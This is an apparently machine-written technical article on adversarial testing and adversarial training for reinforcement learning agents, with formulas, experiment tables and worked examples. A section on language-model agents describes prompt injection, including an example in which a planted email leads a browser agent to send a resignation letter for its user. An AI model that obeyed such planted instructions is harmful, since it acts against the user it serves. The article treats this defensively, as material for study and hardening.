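# Combining adversarial testing and adversarial training for robust reinforcement learning agents

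## Agents, attackers and the two practices

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that earn more reward. Programs trained this way control simulated robots, drive cars in simulators, play Go and, more recently, read email and operate web browsers. Many do very well on average but fail badly in a few situations. Some of these situations arise by accident, and a hostile person can create others. Adversarial testing searches for these situations, and adversarial training trains the program on them so that it stops failing there.

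Both practices grew out of work on image recognition, where researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir showed that deep Q-networks, an early kind of game-playing program, had the same weakness, as Schott, Delas and colleagues describe in their 2024 survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

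### Policies, episodes and return

An agent is a program that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action; the environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, distinguishes the state, which is a complete description of the environment at one moment, from the observation, which may leave things out. A robot might observe its joint angles and velocities but not the wet patch on the floor ahead. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and it may be random, giving each action a probability.

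One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over the episode is its return. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Chance usually enters both the environment and the policy, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims at the average, or expected return:

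$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one episode and $R(\tau)$ is its return. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for raising $J$. REINFORCE runs the policy for a batch of episodes and subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected return, from each episode's return. Then it adjusts the network's weights to make the actions in better-than-baseline episodes more probable and those in worse ones less probable. A rare kind of episode seldom appears in a batch, so it seldom affects the weights. A policy can come close to the highest possible expected return and still have learned almost nothing about a situation that arises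 once in a hundred thousand runs.

### Average and worst case

Suppose policy A earns a return of 100 in 99% of situations and 0 in the remaining 1%, while policy B earns 95 everywhere. A's expected return is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, against 95 for B, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours A. B is better when policies are judged by their worst situation, because its return there is 95 and A's is 0.

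Which policy is better depends partly on what a zero stands for. A's four-point lead is probably worth having if a zero means a late parcel, but few people would accept collisions in exchange for it. The choice also depends on how the situations are chosen. The 1% is only how often the bad situations came up during measurement. Once they make up more than 5% of what the agent meets, A's average drops below 95 and B leads on the mean as well. Schott and colleagues discuss a common cause of such shifts, the gap between a simulator and the real world. An attacker who can produce the bad situations at will can raise their share to 100%.

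An agent is robust to the extent that its performance holds up under changed or hostile conditions. In the example, B is more robust than A, but its return is five points lower wherever A works properly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same trade-off across machine learning: systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, and systems optimised for robustness may lose accuracy. In most cases, according to the taxonomy, no mathematically best compromise exists, so someone has to decide how much everyday performance to give up.

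### What an attacker can control

An attacker is anything that tries to make the agent fail, whether a person, a search procedure or another learned policy. Many papers call the attacker an "adversary". The agent under attack is the defender.

The attacker may control the agent's observations, for instance by adding noise to a camera image or putting stickers on a road sign. Schott and colleagues point out that false observations don't change the true state of the world, so they do harm only if they change the agent's decisions. An attacker can also affect the state itself, and therefore the rest of the episode, by altering a command on its way to a motor, pushing on a robot's body or changing the friction of the floor. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early comparison, rates attacks on the environment's dynamics as a more realistic risk than attacks on observations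 or actions.

The attacker can also choose the layout of the environment and then let the agent act without further interference. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) varied the shape of the track for a simulated car and the starting pose for a simulated humanoid. In games, the attacker can be the opponent, whose moves are part of the agent's environment and who may play purely to draw out mistakes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) lists other agents among the known sources of attack. With agents built on language models, the attacker can also write text that the agent will read.

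*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards to the list of targets. Schott and colleagues exclude them from their account of robustness on the grounds that an agent uses the reward function only during training. Tampering with rewards corrupts learning, which is a different problem from making a properly trained agent fail.

A threat model specifies which of these things the attacker may change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. For camera noise, the limit might be that no pixel changes by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A policy can withstand attacks under one threat model and fail under another, so calling a policy "robust" means little without specifying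 the threat model.

### Language models that act

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a browser, and feed the results back to it. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of applying reinforcement learning to such models. In the older one, an episode is a single step in which the model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score. In the newer one, an episode runs over many steps. Each action is either text or a tool call. A tool call may change the environment, and its result is the next observation. The model receives a reward when it completes the task, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress along the way, and the objective is again expected discounted return.

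Reinforcement learning vocabulary also applies to language-model agents. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, treats the language model and its fixed procedure for generating outputs as a policy, a function from the model's input to a reply or a tool call. That description fits whether or not the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a language-model agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of those it should obey. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to these models receiving data and instructions through a single channel, so a sentence on a web page reaches the model in much the same form as a user's request. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts it somewhere the agent will look, and the user is often the victim. *LivePI* lists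 emails, group chats, local files, web pages, files in code repositories and the responses of other programs as possible places to hide it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example attack on the company's browser agent. The attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf. In the terms used for robots, the attacker corrupted an observation and the policy responded with a disastrous action.

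Attacks through text are harder to limit than changes to pixels, because a researcher can cap the size of a pixel change, but a planted email can contain any words. The agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds. *RAISED* (2026) describes a website that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this instruction is safe from it but can't complete the task. A test should therefore also check whether the agent did what the user asked.

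### Searching, training and the minimax objective

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, searches for situations in which a trained agent fails. Ordinary testing draws situations at random and can miss rare failures; one humanoid agent in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues fell only once in about 110,000 episodes. The Stanford AI Lab describes adversarial testing as a search over sequences of disturbances, such as sensor noise, weather or the behaviour of other road users. The tester may want to find any sequence that causes a failure, find the most probable one, or estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that the agent fails in a situation drawn from a stated distribution. Finding one crash shows that the agent can crash, but the tester can't estimate how often it will without also knowing how probable the disturbances were.

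Adversarial training means training an agent on situations chosen to make it fail. In image recognition, trainers add images altered to cause errors to the training data, with their correct labels. A reinforcement learning agent has no correct label for each step, so it acts in the adversarial situation and the learning algorithm updates its policy as usual from the rewards it collects. Domain randomisation is a milder method that varies properties such as friction, mass and sensor noise at random during training, whereas adversarial training looks for the values that reduce the agent's performance most.

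Wu and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ J(\pi,\delta)$$

In the formula, $\delta$ is one attack, and $\Delta$ is the set of all attacks the threat model allows. $J(\pi,\delta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\delta$, averaged over the chance events the attacker does not control. The minimum is the policy's expected return under its worst allowed attack, and the maximum selects the policy for which that return is highest. Researchers call this a minimax objective because many of them write it with losses in place of returns, which swaps the minimum and maximum and changes nothing else.

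If the attacker in the earlier example can choose the situation, the minimum is 0 for policy A and 95 for policy B, so the formula selects B. If $\Delta$ contains only the option of leaving everything to chance as before, the objective reduces to ordinary expected return, and the formula selects A. The result depends heavily on the choice of $\Delta$, and a bigger set is not always safer. Schott and colleagues warn that if the allowed attacks cover almost any conceivable world, training ends in a policy that gives every action equal probability, because no action is good in all of those worlds.

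Exact solutions exist for problems small enough to list every state in a table, given some restrictive assumptions about $\Delta$. For most realistic agents nobody can compute the inner minimum, so trainers use an actual attacker instead, often a second policy that learns to reduce the defender's return. If the best attack found leaves a return of 60, the true worst case is 60 or lower. A more capable attacker might reduce it to 10, and showing that the return cannot fall below some level requires a proof.

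### The combined loop

Put together, the two practices form a loop:

1. State a threat model. For an email assistant, it might allow the attacker to send one message to the inbox and to rehearse on a copy of the agent, but not to touch the user's request. The attacker succeeds if the agent forwards a private file.
2. Search for failures that the threat model allows.
3. Check that the failures are valid.
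4. Train the agent on the valid ones.
5. Test the retrained agent with a fresh attacker, and go back to the search if it finds new failures.

The validity check is easy to skip, but without it a search rewarded only for finding failures will drift towards situations that could never occur, such as a pedestrian crossing the road at the speed of a train. A survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), calls the balance between exposing failures and keeping scenarios plausible the central challenge for such methods. Other situations could occur, but no agent could succeed in them. To identify these, *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) gives the same task to a separate planning program. The failure is the agent's fault if the planner finds a solution,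 and the task's fault if there is none. This check is weakest for the more complicated agents, because the planner performs poorly in environments with many continuous dimensions, where the number of states to search grows very rapidly.

For language-model agents, *ASEval* (2026) also ran the tasks without attacks and found that most agents completed more than 90% of them, which rules out broken tasks as the main explanation for the failures. Averaged over all the agents, 47.4% of the attack tests triggered unsafe behaviour on the single-run measure and 21.8% on a stricter measure over three runs, so quite a few of the failures depended on chance in a single run. Training on failures that are impossible or hopeless may also worsen the agent's ordinary performance without protecting it from anything.

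The attacker in the last step has to be new because the retrained agent has already trained on the old attacks. A more demanding test uses an adaptive attack, which is built or tuned against the particular defence under test. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. OpenAI runs a version of the loop on its browser agent. An automated attacker looks for new prompt injections, and the company trains updated agents on them, giving priority to those that still work. It also uses the records of successful attacks to repair safeguards outside the model.

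Adversarial testing finds an agent's failures, but without training the agent still commits them. After training, developers need fresh tests to tell whether the agent has become harder to break or has only learned to cope with the attacks its trainers already had.

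## Training against a disturbing opponent, from 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents that played four Atari games, among them Pong and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three different reinforcement learning algorithms, then left the finished policies alone and tampered only with the images the policies received. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, came from image recognition:

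$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image and $L(x)$ is a loss that grows as the policy's preferred action becomes less probable. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. Changes that small disappear when the image is rounded to ordinary 8-bit values, so no viewer could see them, but an attacker could not deliver them through an 8-bit video feed either. A variant that made large changes to a few pixels did more damage, in one case by adding a false ball to Pong.

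Keeping the network's weights secret gave only partial protection. Images computed against one policy also harmed other policies trained for the same game, though to a lesser degree. In most games, this happened even when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms.

Huang and colleagues suggested training on altered images as one defence. Defences against learned attacks on observations appeared from 2020. In the first widely used method of adversarial training for robots, the attacker pushed the robot rather than altering its camera images.

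### The disturber in control theory

Training an agent against an opponent that disturbs it is older than deep reinforcement learning. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from H-infinity control, a way of designing controllers for systems whose equations are only roughly known. If a pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, it moves like a pendulum that matches the model but is being pushed. That push depends on the pendulum's position and speed, so independent random noise imitates it poorly.

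They therefore trained two policies together, an actor that controls the system and a "disturber" that pushes on it. The H-infinity objective behind their method is

$$\min_u\max_w\int_0^\infty\left(\|z\|^2-\kappa^2\|w\|^2\right)dt$$

where $u$ is the actor's control, $w$ is the push, $z$ is the error the actor wants to keep small, and $\kappa$ sets the price the disturber pays for pushing. If the actor can hold the integral at or below zero whatever the disturber does, the total squared error never exceeds $\kappa^2$ times the total squared push. A smaller $\kappa$ demands more resistance, and below some value no controller can supply it.

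In an earlier conference version, Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to swing up. With the training weight of 1 kg, both the robust controller and a standard one succeeded, and the standard one needed fewer swings. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.01 to 0.3, only the robust controller swung the pendulum upright.

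### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended the disturber to neural network policies. They wanted a policy that could, for instance, learn to walk on carpet and still walk on ice. They argued that listing every way the world might differ from the simulator is hopeless, but that many of the differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion.

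The defender receives the ordinary reward $r$ at each step, and the attacker receives $-r$. Both observe the same state and act simultaneously. The attacker can only push on the defender's body, with a force up to a set limit, at points the researchers picked because the defender was weak there.

Training begins with two random policies. The defender first plays a batch of episodes against a frozen attacker, updates its weights from the rewards, and repeats this for a set number of updates. Then the defender is frozen while the attacker learns from its own rewards. The two phases alternate until the round limit. Pinto and colleagues warned against keeping the same attacker throughout, because the defender might learn only that attacker's habits.

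The experiments compared the method with a baseline trained without an attacker, on five control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The baseline used TRPO, a standard algorithm at the time, and the new method used TRPO to train both the agent and the attacker. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method, tested with no disturbance.

| Task | Where the attacker pushed | TRPO alone | With an attacker |
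|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole balanced on a cart) | centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

Each method produced 50 policies per task from different random starts. On average, the policies trained with an attacker did better on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods scored the same. On Swimmer and Hopper, the best policies trained with an attacker were no better than the best trained without one, so the higher average there came from better results in the weaker runs.

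In the more important tests, the researchers changed the environment after training. They varied the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso, and then the friction of the ground on the tasks where it mattered. Policies trained with an attacker kept more of their return in both tests than policies trained without one, and also when mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The attacker had never altered mass or friction in training, so these results support the idea that forces can stand in for modelling errors. The policies also did better against a new attacker trained on the frozen defender, which is less surprising because that attacker used the same kind of force as the old one.

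TRPO alone was a weak baseline, because without a comparison against agents trained under random pushes, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the attacker's skill and how much from being pushed at all. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) made that comparison with a different learning algorithm and 20 random starts per method. On a double pendulum, training with random pushes beat the 2017 method at test forces up to 2 and in eight of nine combinations of masses, but the 2017 method did better at forces of 4 and 6. On a single pendulum, the 2017 method did better with no force, under the largest force and in the worst combination of masses. A skilled attacker can therefore be worth the extra effort, but random pushes are a simple alternative that any new method ought to beat.

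### Attackers that are too strong or too weak

The force limit largely determines what the defender learns. Pinto and colleagues noted that a very large force makes learning unstable and may leave the defender no way to do the task. If the defender falls over within a second whatever it tries, no episode is much better than another, so it has little to learn from.

Sometimes the attacker learns faster than the controller. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful attacker is easier to learn than a stable controller. For example, knocking over a balanced pole takes far less skill than balancing it. They warn that such an attacker can leave the final policy less robust.

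A strong attacker can also make the defender overcautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a large disturbance in open ground, but the same disturbance is fatal on the bridge. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but if the bridge is the only route, an attacker that can always push the agent off teaches it not to set out. In a small grid world with this kind of attacker, a standard method for computing robust policies produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal. This policy is optimal under the minimax objective, given what the attacker could do, but it does not reach the goal.

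*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to keep moving under attack, argues that an attacker trained on the negative of the defender's reward may stop improving. The defender then overfits to this weak attacker, so a high return against it is poor evidence of robustness.

### Why alternating training may never settle

The alternating training is meant to reach an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Freezing one side while the other learns does not guarantee this. Suppose an attacker mostly pushes a robot from the left. The robot learns to lean left, the attacker switches to the right, the robot learns to lean right, and the attacker switches back. Each side improves against its latest opponent in every round, yet the robot is no more robust after a hundred rounds than after two. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective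 Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists both this kind of cycling and divergence among the known failures of minimax training.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that alternation can fail even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest settings in the field. The next state there is a linear function of the present state and the two forces, and the cost is quadratic. In their one-dimensional example, the defender applies a force $u=-Kx$ and the attacker a force $w=-Lx$, where $x$ is the state, so each policy is a single number. The state then changes by the rule

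$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

If the bracket is between −1 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero and the system is stable. Outside that range, the state grows without limit. The defender's loss at each step is $x^2+u^2-2.07\,w^2$. The last term penalises the attacker for the force it uses, much as $\kappa$ did for the disturber.

With $K=-4.6$ and no attacker, the bracket is 0.63, so the controller looks sound. If the controller is then frozen while the attacker trains, raising $L$ increases the defender's cost until the bracket reaches 1 at about $L=2.47$, where the cost becomes infinite. The attacker therefore has no best policy, and the controller fails in the first phase of training.

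A more resistant starting value, $K=-6.6$, survives that phase, with the attacker settling at $L=-2.56$ and the bracket at −0.65. Training fails in the next phase, when the attacker is frozen and the defender learns. The attacker now pushes in fixed proportion to the state and incurs a penalty of about $13.6\,x^2$ at every step, which is subtracted from the defender's total. The defender can therefore lower its total by controlling less, so that the state takes longer to return to zero and the penalties continue. The defender learns to exploit this, and $K$ rises to about −2.92, where the bracket again reaches 1. Pinto and colleagues capped the attacker's force instead of penalizing it, so this particular exploit does not carry over to their tasks, but their method also includes a long phase of training against a frozen opponent.

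Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to start training from a controller that stays stable against its worst attacker, and they give a procedure for turning an ordinary stable controller into one. The attacker then trains fully to its best reply before each small step by the defender. They proved that this training keeps the system stable throughout and converges to the equilibrium. The proof covers linear systems with quadratic costs and does not extend to neural networks that control walking robots. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence for alternating updates in a driving game, but only for an idealised version of the game.

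### Three training schemes on a wind farm

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, show non-convergence in practice. Their simulated farm has two turbines, one behind the other. A controller can turn the front turbine slightly away from the wind, which reduces its own power but steers its wake away from the one behind. The attacker falsifies the sensor readings within limits, for instance by up to 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 metres per second for wind speed, and can change each error by at most a tenth of its limit per step. The reward is the farm's power relative to what it would produce with both turbines facing the wind.

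The first scheme is an arms race in which each new controller trains only against the latest attacker, and each new attacker trains against the latest controller. The second scheme, Synthetic Self Play, draws a past attacker at random for each episode, so the controller keeps training against earlier ones. In the third, self-play, the controller and attacker learn at the same time. Researchers later also used this approach with language models.

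None of the three training methods clearly settled. The arms race and Synthetic Self Play were still fluctuating when training ended, and self-play had levelled off with the attacker ahead. Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of them would ever converge. In the arms race, some generations of controllers lost the ability to run the farm when its sensors were not under attack, and later generations regained it. The attackers also lost ability, and later ones were less effective than the first against a conventional controller.

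Still, the arms race produced the best single controller. Under the worst attack in the final comparison, it made 7.9% more power than the baseline. A controller trained with ordinary random sensor noise lost 39%. In one attack on that controller, the attacker set the rear turbine's power reading to zero, and the controller commanded turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine.

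These figures somewhat overstate how well the arms race performed. The researchers chose its best controller by testing those from many generations against the arms race's own attackers, and they ran only five wind conditions. They also say that different random starts would almost certainly give different results, so the evidence for the ranking of the three schemes is weak. The forgetting is firmer evidence that the last policy may be worse than an earlier one when training does not converge. Developers therefore need to save policies during training and test them all against the same attackers.

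Another response is to train against several attackers at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) keeps a group of attackers and concentrates on the most harmful ones. Updating every attacker in the group worked surprisingly badly. Agents trained against a single attacker withstood simple noise in their actions fairly well, but those trained against the group withstood learned attacks better.

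### Limiting the attacker

Much recent work keeps the 2017 game but changes the attacker's allowed actions or its objective. Lee and Lee have the attacker maximize the defender's total cost divided by the total squared force. Using more force therefore raises the attacker's score only if the cost grows by a larger factor than the squared force. For example, if doubling the force only doubles the cost, the squared force quadruples and the score halves.

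On the double pendulum, agents trained this way fell in 8% of episodes under a steady sideways force of 4, compared with 54–100% for five other methods, including the 2017 one. Under a force of 6, larger than any in training, they fell in 78% of episodes and the others in 87–100%. The method had no such advantage on the single pendulum, where the 2017 method did at least as well under the largest force. Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the attacker helps most where an unregulated one would do the most harm. The test force was constant and not optimised against the agents, so the fall rates are not worst-case figures.

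The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues limit the damage directly. An attack is allowed at a given state and action only if a policy adapted to that attack could still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}}\ \geq\ Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

The $Q$ values are the best returns achievable from that point onwards under the attack in question, under the worst attack in the threat model, and with no attack, respectively. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent could get 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 means that it must still be able to get at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 under the attack in question. Large disturbances can meet this requirement on open ground, but only small ones meet it on the bridge.

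These best returns are unknown for a neural-network agent, so a second network estimates them from the play of a slightly older copy of the agent. Before each attack, the program tries 40 sizes of disturbance and finds the largest one allowed by the estimate. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly below that value, with an occasional harder attack. The guarantee that the task stays achievable is therefore approximate and depends on how accurate the estimates are.

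Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, with attacks on observations and three random starts. Agents trained on disturbances of one fixed size coped well with that size and poorly with much smaller or larger ones. Training on randomly drawn sizes protected agents across a broader range. The reward-preserving agent with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than both, with and without an attack. Schott and colleagues left attacks on the robot's dynamics, as in the bridge example, for future work.

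It is also possible to drop the separate attacker. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, consider an attacker that adds a small error to each of the agent's actions. They train a network to predict the return on the assumption that the worst permitted error will occur at every later step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

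Here $s$ and $a$ are the present state and action, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next ones, and $\delta$ is the error. The policy learns to raise a weighted mix of this pessimistic prediction and the ordinary one. There is no second policy that could learn faster than the defender, but the program must still search for a harmful $\delta$ at each update and finds it only approximately.

On Walker2d, under the strongest attack tested, the method reached a return of 1936, compared with 1415 for the best competing method and 1319 for PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. That attack still reduced the method's return by 59% from its undisturbed level of 4705. PPO's undisturbed return was 4324, so robustness did not reduce ordinary performance here. On HalfCheetah, an older method that did train attackers alongside the agent scored lower than an agent with no robust training, both undisturbed (1461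 against 9745) and under every attack.

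## Searching for rare failures in trained agents, 2018–2019

A fall that happens once in 100,000 episodes barely changes an agent's average return, the main measure in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the AI company DeepMind searched trained agents for failures this rare.

### Why random testing misses rare failures

The obvious test is to run the agent many times and count the failures. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that $n$ random episodes all succeed is

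$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If a developer wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below some small number $\epsilon$ and runs $1/\epsilon$ episodes without a failure, an agent whose failure rate is exactly $\epsilon$ would still pass that test 37% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about $3/\epsilon$ episodes without a failure. So the developer needs at least roughly $1/\epsilon$ episodes for any real confidence, and making the tolerated failure rate ten times smaller requires ten times as many episodes.

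Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that causes accidents more often than once per 100 million miles is not worth deploying. The company must drive at least 100 million miles to check this by ordinary driving, and it needs about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to be 95% confident.

Average return is much easier to measure, provided no single episode can count for too much. If the loss in each episode lies between 0 and $a$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability $1-\delta$, that the measured average understates the true one by less than a margin $m$ after

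$$n\ \geq\ \frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2m^2}$$

episodes. With losses between 0 and 1, about 600 episodes are enough for a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 million, the formula asks for $10^{16}$ times as many. Cleverer statistics can reduce that number, but no formula can extract information about crashes from a test in which none occurred.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

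Uesato and colleagues used 12 numbers to describe the track for their simulated car. They counted any collision with a wall as a failure for the car and a fall as a failure for their humanoid.

The tester could choose the track or the starting pose but could not control chance events during the episode. It was also limited to starts that the environment ordinarily produces, a much narrower threat model than one that allows altered images or pushes. The humanoid's poses came from recordings of another agent that had stayed upright, so that the task would be feasible from each pose and a fall could not be blamed on an absurd start.

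Because running an episode was slower than running a small neural network, the researchers trained a network to estimate $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails from start $x$, and used it to choose which starts to run episodes from. They called the network an adversarial value function because it predicts the return of an attacker who earns a reward of 1 for each failure.

Such a network learns from examples of failure, but a well-trained agent rarely fails. A humanoid agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall about three times in 300,000 episodes, which is more episodes than its whole training took. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the training records already contained those falls. From these records, the researchers discarded the opening stretch, when the agent failed very frequently, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last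 200,000 for the humanoid. The network received each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could account for how weak that version of the agent was.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the failure probability splits into two factors:

$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the version of the agent, $g(x)$ is the difficulty of the start and $h(\theta)$ is that version's weakness. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The network's estimate of $h$ can be badly wrong without much harm. If the network predicts failure rates of 20% and 10% for two starts whose true rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the tester still chooses the more dangerous one.

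Real agents are less clear-cut, and the assumption can be entirely wrong. Suppose early versions of a humanoid fall when they start with bent knees, while the finished agent falls only when it starts with its weight on one foot. The network would keep selecting bent-knee starts. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures do not resemble the earlier ones.

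### Finding a first failure

To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of random starts, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent succeeds, the program draws a new batch. New batches keep the search from getting stuck on a start that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous. That could happen if the program instead ran the single worst start repeatedly until chance produced a failure, which would be the quickest strategy if the predictor were perfect.

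The researchers compared this search with random testing and with a simple alternative that reruns the starts from which the agent failed in training, most recent first. The table gives the expected number of episodes to a first failure. Each entry is the median across five agents, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Rerunning training failures | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
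| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | nothing to rerun | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

A tester who ran the median humanoid agent for a tenth as many random episodes as it trained on would see no falls about 78% of the time. Someone who tested that agent on 27,000 episodes would probably have declared it safe.

Guided search reduces testing time by less than it reduces the number of episodes, because the predictor also needs training. Random testing took an expected 77 hours to make the humanoid fall, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. That is a 61-fold reduction in time, compared with about 3,100-fold in episodes. For driving, the reductions were 27-fold in time and 198-fold in episodes. The number of episodes would matter more on a physical robot, because each episode wears the hardware and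 needs a person's attention.

Batch size mattered less than one might expect. The median search took 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid with batches a tenth as large, and 3 and 11 episodes with batches ten times as large. Larger batches rely more on the predictor, so these results also indicate that the starts it scored highest were in fact dangerous.

### Why old failures make a poor test

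Rerunning old failures needs no predictor, and on the humanoid it usually beat random testing. For one of the five humanoid agents, however, rerunning the old failures produced no new ones. That agent had learned to cope with the poses it had fallen from before, but it still fell from others. The tester had to go back to random starts, and finding a failure was expected to take 220,000 episodes.

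The researchers had already given the driving agents a hand-made form of adversarial training by using tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut the agents' failure rate about 20-fold. Fewer than 20 of the training tracks could also occur in the test, and none of these had caused a crash, so there were no relevant crashes to rerun. The guided search still found a crash in about five episodes. Checking the agents only against their training record would therefore have revealed no problems, even though many failures remained after adversarial training.

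### From failures to a failure rate

A search that finds a fall in 33 episodes does not show that the agent falls once in 33 episodes, because it deliberately picks bad starts. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester still favours dangerous starts, but counts each failure by less if its start came up more often in the test than it does ordinarily. After $n$ episodes, the estimated failure rate is

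$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

In this formula, $p(x)$ is the probability of start $x$ in ordinary use, $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester picks it, and $C_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. On average, start $x$ contributes its probability of selection, $q(x)$, times its weight, $p(x)/q(x)$, times its chance of failure. The $q(x)$ cancels, so the estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives a nonzero probability to every start from which the agent can fail.

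Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs from 1% of its starting conditions and never fails from the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, so random testing takes 100,000 episodes on average to produce a failure. A tester who knows the bad starting conditions and runs only those needs 1,000, but will measure a failure rate of 0.001, which is 100 times too high. Each bad condition comes up 100 times as often in this test as in ordinary use, so weighting each failure by 0.01 corrects the estimate to 0.00001. After 100,000 episodes, the targeted tester has about 100 failures to work with, while the random tester has one on average and a 37% chance of having none.

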